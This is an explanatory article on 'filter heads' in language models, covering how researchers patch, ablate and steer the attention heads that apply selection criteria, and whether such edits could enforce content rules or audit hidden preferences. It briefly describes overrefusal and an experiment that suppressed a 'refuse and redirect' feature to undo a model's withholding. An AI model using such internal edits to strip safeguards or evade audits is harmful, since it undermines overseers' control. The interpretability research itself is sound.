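# Using the attention heads that apply selection criteria to steer or audit language models

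## What a selection criterion inside a model is, and what editing or reading it would mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the line "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked to find the fruit, it answers "Peach". *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered 99.3% of 1,024 questions of this kind. Between the question and the reply, the model has to apply a test that only "Peach" passes.

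A selection criterion is a predicate, a yes-or-no test that applies to an item, such as "is a fruit" or "is an actor by profession". Most programming languages have an operation, usually named "filter", that takes a collection and a predicate and returns the items that satisfy it. Language models contain something similar. A small number of attention heads, which Sen Sharma and colleagues named filter heads, encode the predicate in a form that the researchers were able to move from one prompt to another.

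If a selection criterion can be located inside a model, people might edit it to make the model follow a rule about what to leave out. They might also read it to learn which criterion is driving the model's choices when the model gives no explanation or a false one. Both proposals belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Most of the relevant experiments used related techniques rather than filter heads, the attention heads that apply selection criteria, so this section explains what the parts are and what each technique can show.

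### From a list of words to a choice

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Llama, "Ukulele" begins with the token "Uk". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-70B). Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

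Both blocks add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting the vector they receive. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logits determine each token's probability of coming next.

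In the fruit example the final position is the colon after "Answer". Nothing at that position mentions a peach. Something has to fetch the information from earlier in the text, and only attention can do so. An attention block consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors. The query represents what a position looks for, the key what each position offers for matching, and the value what the head copies when the two match. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the rule that sets how much weight each position receives:

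attention = softmax(q·k / √d)

Here q·k is the dot product of the query and key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when the vectors point the same way. Each vector has d entries. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products tend to grow in size as d increases. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and they suspected that very large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one.

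Suppose the list holds only a peach, a scooter and a phone, and the query at the final position encodes "is a fruit". Let the scaled scores, after the division by √d, be 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the head gives the peach a weight of about 0.94, the scooter 0.05 and the phone 0.02. The head therefore copies information to the final position almost entirely from the peach. If the query instead encodes "is a vehicle" and the keys stay the same, the scores might become 1, 4 and 0, which would give the scooter a weight of about 0.94 and the peach 0.05.

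The numbers are invented, and a real head spreads its attention over every token in the prompt, but the arithmetic is the same. It also explains why editing the query is attractive. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends is separable from what it copies once it attends there. An engineer who changes the query changes which item the head picks up, but not what the head would copy from any given item.

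### Methods for reading and changing internal values

A high attention weight does not prove that a head affects the output, since later layers may not use what it writes or may cancel it. Researchers therefore test a head's effect by changing values inside the model. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check how the output changes. If copying the query from a "find the fruit" prompt makes the model name the fruit in a prompt that asks for a vehicle, the query carried the criterion.

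In ablation, by contrast, the researcher disables a component, or removes a direction from the internal values, and looks for what the model can no longer do. The researcher also has to choose what to put in the component's place. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results when they set outputs to zero, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value, so they used averages instead.

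A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes. This is a serious limitation for auditing, because a probe could find an applicant's sex in the internals of a model whose decisions never depend on it.

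Steering adds a vector to the model's internal values while it runs. A common method averages the residual-stream vectors from texts that show some property, does the same for texts that show its opposite, and subtracts one average from the other. The engineer then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds it when the model runs on new inputs. Query-space steering applies the same method to queries. Adding a vector s to the query changes each item's scaled score by s·k/√d, so the effect depends on the item's key, k. Steering in the right direction may still be too weak to change which item gets the most attention. If steering towards vehicles raises the scooter's score from 1 to 3 and leaves the peach at 4 and the remaining item at 0, the peach still gets 0.72 of the attention and the scooter gets 0.27.

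Steering is a form of representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes representation engineering as a pipeline that identifies how a model represents a concept, then uses that knowledge to steer the representation and so control behaviour. In one example, researchers instruct a model to be honest in some prompts and to lie in others, take the difference between the internal values, and use the resulting direction to push the model towards truthful answers. The survey includes methods that alter a model's weights but excludes activation patching, because patching replaces a value outright. By that standard, shifting a filter head's query slightly is representation engineering, while replacing the whole query is patching.

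### Three meanings of "filtering out"

The word "filter" is ambiguous. In programming, a filter keeps the items that match, but in everyday English, to filter something out is to remove it. People who hope to use filter heads for safety may also have any of three tasks in mind.

One reason a model may not mention an item is that it chose a different one from a list. The prompt contains all the candidates and states the criterion. If it asks for the fruit in a list that includes a peach and a bus, the model answers "peach" and leaves out the bus. Sen Sharma and colleagues found filter heads on this kind of task.

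Another is refusing a request or withholding content. There may be no list, and the model has to judge the request as a whole and then produce a different sort of answer. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) shows how fine this judgement can be. A safety-trained model should refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but such models also refuse people who want a realistic prop knife for a play, a fault known as overrefusal. "Is harmful" is also a predicate, in a sense, but a model may not apply it with the same machinery. Zhang and colleagues describe work that traced refusal to a few directions in the residual stream, and other work that traced it to a small set of attention heads. Whether those heads overlap with filter heads is an empirical question.

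The last is rejecting a candidate in a decision, such as a job applicant or a patient whom a model judges not to need treatment. Here the model may see one case at a time, and the criterion may combine many properties, some of which nobody mentioned. Zhang and colleagues recount an experiment by Ahsan and colleagues (2025), who replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The text the model wrote about the patient changed from "Ms." to "Mr.", and its answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no, although nobody had asked it to sort patients by sex. This patch changed the description of the case, whereas editing a filter head's query changes the criterion applied to it. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence that editing the query would change a decision.

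### The proposed uses and their requirements

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists better auditing and more precise control among the field's goals. Reading a model's selection criteria would be a form of auditing, and editing them would be a form of control.

To control a model, an operator (the business or person who deploys it) sets a content rule, an instruction about what the model must leave out, refuse or let through. Suppose a shop wants its assistant never to recommend weapons. An engineer might edit the queries of the relevant heads so that they attend less to weapons than to other items. But the shop could also state the rule in the prompt, so an internal edit is worthwhile only if it does something the prompt cannot.

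An auditor would look for hidden preferences, which are criteria that affect a model's choices but that the model does not disclose. The auditor would record the filter heads' queries while the model ranks candidates, and try to work out which predicate they encode. Encouragingly, when Sen Sharma and colleagues added the question "Which of the above statements are false?" to a text, the filter heads attended to the ends of the false statements. But the prompt supplied that criterion, and a hidden preference is harder to recover because no prompt contains it.

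Sen Sharma and colleagues, who discovered filter heads, acknowledge in their ethics statement that interpretability findings "do not directly translate to safety improvements without additional work", and they warn against extending their results to other domains without validation. The additional work consists of meeting four requirements.

First, the edit must change what the model writes as intended, because an operator cares about the output and not just a head's attention pattern. Goyal and Daumé call this efficacy. The equivalent for an auditor is that the reading must be causal, meaning that changing the criterion the auditor claims to have found should change the model's choices. If it doesn't, the auditor has only a probe result.

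The component must also account for the whole decision, and Wang and colleagues show that this cannot be assumed. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads. They then tested whether the circuit was faithful (it performs the task as well as the whole model), complete (it includes every part the model uses) and minimal (it includes nothing irrelevant). It failed the hardest of these tests. They also found backup heads, which copy the right name into the answer only when the experimenter disables the heads that normally do so. An operator who switched off the obvious components could therefore find the model giving the same answer through others, and an auditor who read only the obvious components could certify a model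 whose preference operates elsewhere.

Researchers need to establish what a set of heads does together, and testing components one by one will not settle this. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), explanations often depend on the assumption that a head's measured effect stays the same when other parts of the model change, which patching one site at a time generally cannot test. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the predicted interaction between two sites was over ten times more visible, by a mean-square measure, when the experimenters patched both at once.

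An edit must change little besides its target. Goyal and Daumé call this specificity, and they distinguish damage to general abilities, such as fluent writing or arithmetic, from damage to behaviour close to the target. The second kind is easier to miss, since the shop's assistant might write as well as ever but stop recommending kitchen knives. Reading a model's internals doesn't change the model, so the corresponding risk for an auditor is a false accusation. The auditor might detect a legitimate criterion, such as years of experience, and mistake it for an illegitimate one that is correlated with it.

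Finally, the result must hold on new inputs, including ones designed to defeat it. An edit that keeps working on unfamiliar prompts may still weaken the model's neighbouring safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. Goyal and Daumé list twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks, none of which had tested whether those safeguards survive jailbreak attempts after an edit. Wehner and colleagues likewise say that representation engineering needs better reliability and robustness to unfamiliar inputs, among other improvements, before it is usable in practice. An audit faces the same difficulty, because the model will meet cases the auditor has not seen. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on safety in systems of many AI agents, argues that interpretability helps in auditing decisions but cannot yet replace comprehensive tests of behaviour. An auditor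 who found a suspicious criterion in a hiring model's queries would still have to change the applicants' details and see who gets rejected.

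## Patching experiments that move a criterion from one prompt to another

Most of the evidence for filter heads comes from activation patching. Sen Sharma and colleagues (ICLR 2026) took a criterion stated in one prompt and made the model apply it in a prompt with a different request. Both proposed uses, steering and auditing, depend on that result.

### Three runs of one model

The basic experiment uses two prompts. For example, the source prompt lists a cherry, a knife, a pen and an ambulance and asks for the fruit. The destination prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone and asks for the vehicle. The lists share no items, and the destination list must include an item that meets the source prompt's criterion, as the peach does here.

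In the source run, the researchers give the model the first prompt and record the query that a head computes at the last token, the colon after "Answer". In the destination run, they give it the second prompt and change nothing, and the model answers "Scooter". In the patched run, they give it the second prompt again but replace the head's query at the last token with the recorded one. The keys and values still come from the second prompt.

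Head 19 in layer 35 of Llama-3.3-70B, for example, attended to the fruit in the source run and to the vehicle in the destination run. In the patched run, it attended to the fruit in the new list, although the prompt still specified a vehicle.

Sen Sharma and colleagues chose their prompts so that the source answer, the destination answer and the target were always different. The patch has failed if the model still answers "scooter". An answer of "peach" means the model has applied the fruit criterion to a list that was not in the source prompt, a result that copying the word "cherry" could not explain.

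### How the researchers chose 79 heads

Patching one head at a time raised the target's logit, but often too little to change the answer. Head 19 in layer 35 raised it by about 3.5, the next strongest head by about 1.4, and most of the others by less than 0.2. The unpatched heads still carry the vehicle criterion, and backup heads like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 may undo part of the change.

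The researchers therefore searched for a set of heads that works together. They gave every head in the model a mask value m, either 1 or 0, and set its query at the last token to

new query = m × (source query) + (1 − m) × (destination query)

A head with m = 1 receives the source query, and a head with m = 0 keeps its own. An optimiser then looked for the mask with the lowest loss over 1,024 examples:

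loss = −(logit of the target) + (mean logit of the other items) + λ × (number of heads with m = 1)

The first term favours raising the peach, and the second favours lowering the binder, watch, scooter and phone. The third adds a fixed penalty of λ per head, so the optimiser has reason to keep a head only if it improves the other two terms by more than λ. The researchers tried values of λ up to 1 and got the best results at 0.02. This left 79 heads, under 2% of the model's total, mostly in its middle layers. Lower values of λ let in heads that added noise, and higher values removed heads that were necessary to the set.

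They also tried picking the 79 heads that attend most selectively to the correct item, and the 79 with the largest individual effects. The learned mask beat both of these simpler methods. However, it selects heads by the effect of patching them, so it identifies a good place to intervene, but this doesn't show that the model needs these heads or that no others carry the criterion. Ablation experiments test whether the model needs them.

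To get the causality score, the researchers patch all the chosen heads at once and measure the share of cases in which the target is then the most probable item on the destination list. They normally use 512 examples that the model answered correctly without a patch. The score is a harder test to pass than a rise in the target's logit, because the peach has to become more probable than the scooter. But it compares the peach only with the other four items on the list, so a case counts as a success if the peach is more probable than those four, even when the model's most likely next word isn't on the list.

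For the main results, the researchers patched the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, because the model may start to filter before it reaches the colon. Patching only the colon lowered the score for objects slightly, from 0.863 to 0.819.

### Which criteria the patch can move

The researchers chose the heads using only questions about types of object, such as fruits and vehicles, then tested the same heads on other criteria. They did this in Llama-3.3-70B, in Google's Gemma-27B, and in a smaller model from each family.

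| Criterion | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Llama-8B | Gemma-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.856 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.756 | 0.828 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Nationality, with a reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.525 | 0.387 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Country of a landmark, with a reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
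| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.018 | – | – |

The most impressive result in the table is that heads chosen for telling fruit from vehicles can also transfer "is an actor" from one list of celebrities to another, almost as well as they transfer "is a fruit". These heads seem to represent whichever criterion the prompt supplies, with no separate set for each criterion.

The patch was less reliable for nationality. It moved that criterion in only half of the cases, even though Llama-70B picked out the person from the right country 99.2% of the time without the patch. Missing information about the items may be part of the reason. A query for "is from China" can only match Jet Li if the key at his name already carries his nationality, and the model may not have retrieved it by then. The reminder in the table tests this idea by adding a line before the list, such as "Recall the nationality of these people".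 It raised Llama's score by about 12 points for nationality and 9 for landmarks, but more than a third of the nationality cases remain unexplained. This weakness is unfortunate because someone auditing a hiring model would care far more about nationality than about fruit.

Patching fails almost completely when the criterion is rhyme. The heads also lose their usual attention pattern when the model has to count letters or alphabetize words. They could therefore apply a content rule about what things are, but probably not one about spelling or banned phrasing.

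### Languages, formats and tasks

The criterion also transfers well between prompts in different languages. In Gemma-27B, the researchers patched queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and every combination scored between 0.760 and 0.852. An English query worked slightly better on Thai lists (0.852) than on English ones (0.824). Switching between a list on one line and a bulleted list made almost no difference. Llama-70B was similarly robust, and its score stayed near 0.8 when the destination list held seven distractors.

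When both prompts put the question before the list instead of after it, causality fell to nearly zero in Llama-70B and to 0.055 in Gemma-27B, because the models then relied mainly on match flags, marks that they store in the items as they read them. The queries still carried the criterion, since a query that Sen Sharma and colleagues recorded in a question-first prompt scored 0.398 when they patched it into a prompt with the question last. The strong results above come from prompts with the question last, but operators usually state their rules at the start, before the model sees any of the material that the rules cover.

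The researchers also varied the task. In four of their six tasks, the model has to pick the one item that fits, the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice list, the first item that fits, or the last. Heads found on one of these tasks generally scored at least 0.70 on the others, although those found on the multiple-choice version did less well. The queries sometimes transferred less well than the heads. A query taken from a "first" or "last" question worked poorly on other tasks, presumably because it mixes the criterion with the instruction about which match to take.

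In the remaining two tasks, the model has to count the items that fit or say whether there are any. Heads found on the picking tasks failed at counting, but heads found on counting worked to some extent on the picking tasks, so counting seems to use some of the same mechanisms plus others. For the yes-or-no question ("Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?"), even the heads found on that task scored poorly. Llama-70B answers 91% of these questions correctly, so it must have another way of doing it. Filter heads are therefore least useful for the many content checks that take this form, such as checking whether a text contains a weapon.

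Performance across tasks was slightly weaker again in the two smaller models. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that a head in a small model has to serve several functions, which would leave the criterion more entangled with other information.

### What the query carries

Similarity to the old answer can account for little of the patching effect. If the source answer is "cherry", the recorded query might select a peach over a scooter only because a peach is more similar to a cherry. The researchers tested this with source prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none, so the query had no fruit answer to encode. The patched queries still selected the right item in 410 of 512 cases, a score of 0.80. This is useful for auditors because it suggests that a criterion can be present in the query even when none of the candidates meets it.

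In a second control, the researchers patched in the fruit query as before and, in the same run, swapped the keys of the peach and an unrelated item, such as a phone. The fruit query now matches the key at the phone's position, so the head should attend there and copy information about the phone. As predicted, the model ranked the unrelated item first in 432 of 552 cases (0.783), even though the prompt specified a vehicle and the patched query specified a fruit.

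So the query carries the criterion, which the head compares with the facts in each item's key. Changing only the query would not help an operator with an item whose key lacks the relevant fact. The nationality results give some indication of how often keys might lack that fact when the items are people. Nobody has tried this with deliberately disguised items.

Filter heads overlap little with function vector heads, the known type they were most likely to match. Function vector heads carry a compact code for the task that a few worked examples demonstrate. Given examples of words and their opposites, for instance, they carry something like "give the opposite". Both types cluster in the middle layers, but when the researchers took 79 of each from Llama-70B, only seven heads appeared in both sets. Patching the function vector heads produced a causality score of 0.002. Heads that copy single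 tokens scored zero, as did random heads.

Concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word that spans several tokens, scored 0.080. They raised the target's logit by 5.2 on average, against 9.0 for the filter heads, but rarely changed which item ranked first. Logit change alone would make them look more than half as effective as filter heads.

### Adding criteria, and the problem of "not"

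A real content rule often covers several categories. Because a head's score for an item is the product of query and key, adding two queries adds their scores. In the invented example from the previous section, the fruit query gave the peach 4, the scooter 1 and the phone 0, and the vehicle query gave them 1, 4 and 0. The summed query gives them 5, 5 and 0. After the softmax, the peach and the scooter each get almost half of the attention and the phone gets almost none, so the head now selects for "fruit or vehicle".

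Sen Sharma and colleagues added the queries from two source prompts and patched the sum into a third prompt, which asked for something else and whose list had exactly one item that met either criterion. The model picked that item in 334 of 512 cases, or 65%. That is high for such a crude operation, but well below the 86% for a single criterion. Adding the queries would also give an item that met both criteria a higher score than an item that met only one, so the sum doesn't fully distinguish "or" from "and". The experiment couldn't measure how much this matters, because each list had only one qualifying item.

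Most content rules, though, specify what to leave out, so they need "not". For negated criteria, the filter heads paper has only pictures of attention, which show the 79 heads attending to the items that satisfied a negated predicate. The researchers did not patch a negated query into another prompt. The pictures are weaker evidence than patching, since heads chosen by their attention made a worse set for patching than heads chosen by the learned mask. They also did not report subtracting a query. In the toy example, reversing the fruit query would send most of the attention to the phone, but a real head also scores every comma and every word of the question, and a reversed query might score those just as highly.

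*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect trouble. It tested six open models on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", checking which of two words each model preferred as the completion. The models were right at least 91.8% of the time on the versions without "not", but only between 45.2% and 57.6% of the time on the negated versions, which is about chance.

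Adding "not" shifted the balance between the two words in the right direction in over 95% of cases, but too weakly. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attention in the middle layers builds a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes solids and liquids. To a lesser extent, it also suppresses the original concept. Later attention heads then promote words merely associated with the concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When the researchers stopped the later layers from bringing in information from elsewhere in the sentence, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69% at the best setting for each model.

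This matters as much for reading a model's internal states as for editing them. An auditor might correctly find the criterion "not an amphibian" in the middle layers, and the model might still answer "frog".

Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often those that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer again. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 71% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. A person would presumably rule Madrid out because they know it is the capital. According to Yoon and colleagues, the models they examined instead weaken the heads that retrieve "Madrid" and promote a default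 alternative such as "Paris", but still answer "Madrid" if it has enough support.

The two groups disagree about how much suppression contributes. Their questions may explain some of the disagreement, since "not a gas" leaves two obvious alternatives while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world. Neither group gave its models a list to choose from, and exclusion may be easier when the alternatives are already in the prompt. Until someone patches a negated query, though, an engineer would be wiser to use the heads to find the forbidden items and then block those items. This edit differs from the one in the patching experiments and would need its own test.

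### How precise an edit to the query could be

The patch sometimes fails because the query carries over the position of the old answer along with the criterion. For example, when the cherry came first in the source list, the model sometimes chose the first item of the destination list, a binder. This is a little surprising, because the researchers recorded the queries before the model applied its positional encoding, the adjustment that marks each token's position. Sen Sharma and colleagues think the position still gets in because the filter heads sit in different layers, so a later head's query already reflects what earlier heads wrote about the source list.

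To fix this, they wrote several versions of the same source prompt with the answer in different places, recorded the query from each, and averaged them. Averaging largely cancels out the positions and leaves the criterion. It improved the causality scores by 7 to 10 points, and the main results above include it. An auditor could similarly shuffle the order of the applicants and average the queries, since with a single ordering they might mistake a habit of choosing the first applicant for a preference about the applicants themselves.

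The criterion also appears to take up only part of each query. The match between a query and a key depends on one matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece compares one direction in the vector at the last token with one direction in the vector at the item. The researchers learned a second mask, over these pieces, and patched only the ones it selected.

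Without the averaging trick, selected pieces of the query from the filter heads alone scored 0.766 for objects and 0.752 for professions, roughly what whole queries would score. Pieces from every head in the model scored lower, at 0.627 and 0.420, but leaving out those from layer 52 onwards raised the scores to 0.811 and 0.773. An engineer could therefore change less than the whole query and keep most of the effect. The causality score does not measure whether the smaller edit would also cause fewer side effects.

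It is less clear what information the heads pass on. The researchers tested this by patching the heads' outputs instead of their queries. They used two multiple-choice prompts with the same items in a different order and with different option letters, so that the old answer and the old position pointed to different options. The patch raised the scores of both options, so the heads' outputs seem to encode both the selected item's identity and its position in the list. But the researchers call the result somewhat inconclusive, because the output of an early filter head might carry the criterion itself, which later filter heads would then apply again. If the outputs do encode both, an edit that removed the item's identity would still leave its position for later layers to use.

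### Limits, and the follow-up studies of 2026

These experiments used short prompts written from a few templates, and Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the templates may have favoured one strategy inside the model over others. They also scored only the first token of each answer, so "Clint" counted as Clint Eastwood, and they did not check what the model would have written next. Making a shopping assistant avoid weapons for three paragraphs requires much more than a correct first token. The four models come from only two families, Llama and Gemma. Most scores come from one random sample of 512 examples, so a figure like 0.863 has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, which is small enough to leave the main contrasts intact.

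Two later studies extended the work to models that take images as well as text. Both come from the same laboratory at Northeastern University, so neither is an independent replication.

The earlier experiment moves the attention directly instead of moving a criterion. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, found 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from Alibaba, that attend to whichever part of a picture the model is describing. They gave the model six-panel comic strips and forced these heads to attend to a panel the researchers had chosen. The model then described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Forcing random heads had no such effect, and forcing all 1,152 heads made the output unusable. Using fewer than 100 heads gave only partial control. The method requires the experimenter to know in advance where the heads should attend, which a filter head computes itself.

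The later study is closer to the original experiment. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed the same model a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside the star. Their design improves on the earlier one because the source and target runs differ in both picture and question, and the patched model would give a different letter depending on whether the patch carried over the request, the layout, the location of the answer or the answer itself. They also chose the heads using one set of examples and tested them on 500 others.

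Patching the queries of eight heads transferred the request in 81.0% of cases, so that a model asked about the star gave the letter inside the heart. Patching the keys that eight heads read transferred the layout of the picture in 83.1%. Patching both made the model select the location of the source run's answer in 95.0%. The key-swap experiment in Llama showed the same split between queries and keys.

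The matching happens earlier in the prompt in Qwen than in Llama, however. Llama's filter heads carry the criterion at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Qwen's heads did their matching at the word "star" in the question, and other heads then carried the location of the right panel to the end. When Gandikota and colleagues patched everything at the final colon, one layer at a time, the request moved in at most 6.2% of cases. An auditor who relied on the Llama results and looked for the criterion there would have found the location of a panel but almost no trace of why it was chosen.

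## Ablation experiments and the second route to the same choice

The patching experiments did not show whether the model depends on its filter heads. If it can make the same choice another way, the shop's assistant might still recommend a weapon after an engineer correctly edits every filter head.

### What the model loses without its filter heads

Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled the heads by restricting their attention at the last token of the prompt to the text's opening marker, which contains no information about the list. They tested Llama-70B on 512 questions that it had answered correctly, so its accuracy before the ablation was 100%. For comparison, they also disabled random heads.

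| Task | Filter heads disabled | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the item that fits | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick its letter (multiple choice) | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first that fits | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last that fits | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the items that fit | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether any item fits | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

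The model clearly needs these heads to pick an item, but the table doesn't show what they contribute. The researchers' sample multiple-choice prompt has six options, so a model that had lost only the criterion and was guessing would be right about one time in six. The 0.4% accuracy is far below that, so the ablation probably disrupts something else too, such as the ability to fetch any option from the list. A blocked head can neither compare the items nor copy one.

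Function vector heads illustrate the same problem. Disabling 79 of them lowered accuracy to 88.3%, although patching their queries had almost never moved a criterion. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that these heads contribute other information, such as the expected answer format. An ablation can therefore show that a task needs a component without showing what the component contributes, which takes patching to find out.

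The last row of the table matters most for content rules because many such rules take this form. Llama-70B answered these questions almost as well without the heads, so controlling those heads would not control its answers.

However, for each row of the table, the researchers disabled the heads they had found on that task, so the last row covers 21 heads, not the 79 that pick items. Patching those 21 had little effect even on presence checks, so the search may have missed the heads that matter for them. The model may also have finished the check at an earlier token, perhaps in the question itself, which this ablation would not have affected.

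### Marks on the items

Language models use causal attention, which means the vector at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. This restriction affects accuracy as well as the internal mechanism. Ok and Lee, in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found that models did over 14 percentage points better on multiple-choice questions about a passage when the passage came before the question and options than when it came last. When the passage comes last, the options cannot draw on it.

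The same restriction applies to lists. The model can check each item as it reads it and leave a match flag only if the question comes first. If the list comes first, the model processes "peach" before it reads that the question is about fruit, so it has to apply the criterion later. Llama-70B is equally accurate in both orders, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the change in mechanism.

To test whether the model uses match flags, Sen Sharma and colleagues first removed them. They ran the model on a neutral text that contained the word "peach" but no criterion, and recorded the residual stream at that word in every layer. They then substituted these values for the peach's own in the original prompt, and did the same for every other item. The model still had the facts about each item but no record of whether it matched. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first, but only to 96.06% when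 it came last, which shows that the substitution itself does little damage. Since 46.09% is still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five items, the model must have some other way to find the answer.

They then added a match flag to a wrong item. Suppose the list is a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife, and the prompt asks for the vehicle. The researchers ran the same list with a question about animals, recorded the values at "monkey", and put them into the vehicle prompt. They also replaced the values at each of the other four items with values from a run whose question that item did not satisfy, so only the monkey had a match flag.

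In the same run, they replaced the values at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, with values from a prompt that asked for the fruit in the same list. When they did this in an early layer, the model chose the monkey, although neither question had asked for an animal. In late layers, the replacement carried over the finished answer, "peach". When the question came last, inserting the flag made almost no difference.

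The monkey's flag came from a question about animals but still worked in a prompt about vehicles, so it seems to record that an item matched but not what it matched. In an audit, the flags might show which applicant a hiring model favours, but the auditor would have to compare many flagged and unflagged applicants to work out the criterion.

The model has not abandoned its filter heads when the question comes first. Patching queries between the two arrangements shows how much they still contribute. These are the causality scores for Gemma-27B:

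| Query recorded from a prompt with | Patched into a prompt with the question last | Patched into a prompt with the question first |
|---|---|---|
| the question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| the question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The right-hand column is relevant to an operator who wants to edit a question-first prompt. A query from a question-last prompt imposed its criterion there in 41% of cases, so a strong enough query can sometimes override the flags. The bottom row matters for an auditor, who has to read whatever query the model produced. A query from a question-first prompt carried the criterion only weakly, even into a prompt whose items had no competing flags. Llama-70B did better on that transfer, but still far below its usual score.

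Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found similar marks in two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Their prompts put a question before four lettered options. They trained a probe on school science questions to predict, from the line break after each option, whether the model would choose that option. In the middle and later layers, the same probe identified the right option every time on a colour-matching task.

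They also tested whether the mark affects the answer. They took pairs of prompts in which the correct answer had a different letter, and moved the mark in the altered prompt back to the original letter by changing a single direction in the residual stream. They measured the effect as

faithfulness = (patched logit − altered logit) / (original logit − altered logit)

where each logit is the score of the original letter. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original score. Llama scored 0.75 to 0.87 and Qwen 0.38 to 0.45. The marks therefore affect the answer in both models, but Qwen's choice depends less on this one direction.

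The LessWrong post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* offers some evidence on the other side. It compared the heads that contribute most directly to the right answer in three Llama 3 models, each tested on a different kind of question. The heads were nearly identical whether the question came first or last. Since a model can't flag the correct option before it has seen the question, the post concludes that such flags are not the main mechanism in either arrangement. But the same head could copy out an item that it found by its flag in one prompt and by its properties in another, and the post acknowledges that a list of heads would not reveal the difference. The removal experiment deserves more weight because it changed the flags themselves.

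### What this implies for rules in a system prompt

An operator's rule usually sits in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's first message, so it comes before the content, like the question in the experiments above. Models probably apply such rules at least partly by marking content as they read it, in which case editing the filter heads' queries would achieve less than the 0.863 from the main patching experiment suggests. This is an inference from experiments that used short lists and no system prompt.

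If this is right, repeating the rule after the content might make the filter heads more useful to an engineer. But the repetition might improve compliance on its own, so a fair test would have to repeat the rule both with and without the internal edit.

An Anthropic paper, *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), complicates the inference. It studied 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before each question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The paper presents the work as preliminary, but the behavior it studies is closer to a content rule than finding a fruit is, because the model withholds information in response to something it read earlier.

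The researchers examined the model's features, which are directions in its internal values that correspond to recognisable concepts. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, but the heads that normally pick out the answer now attended differently. Their queries contained a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which lowered attention to any option whose key contained a "harm detection" feature. With both effects present, the heads often attended to the wrong option.

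Suppressing "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. So a condition at the start of the prompt can act through queries even when the options are already marked. This is encouraging for query edits, but this edit removed a restriction, whereas an operator would usually want to add one. Nobody has shown that these heads are filter heads, either.

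### Backup components

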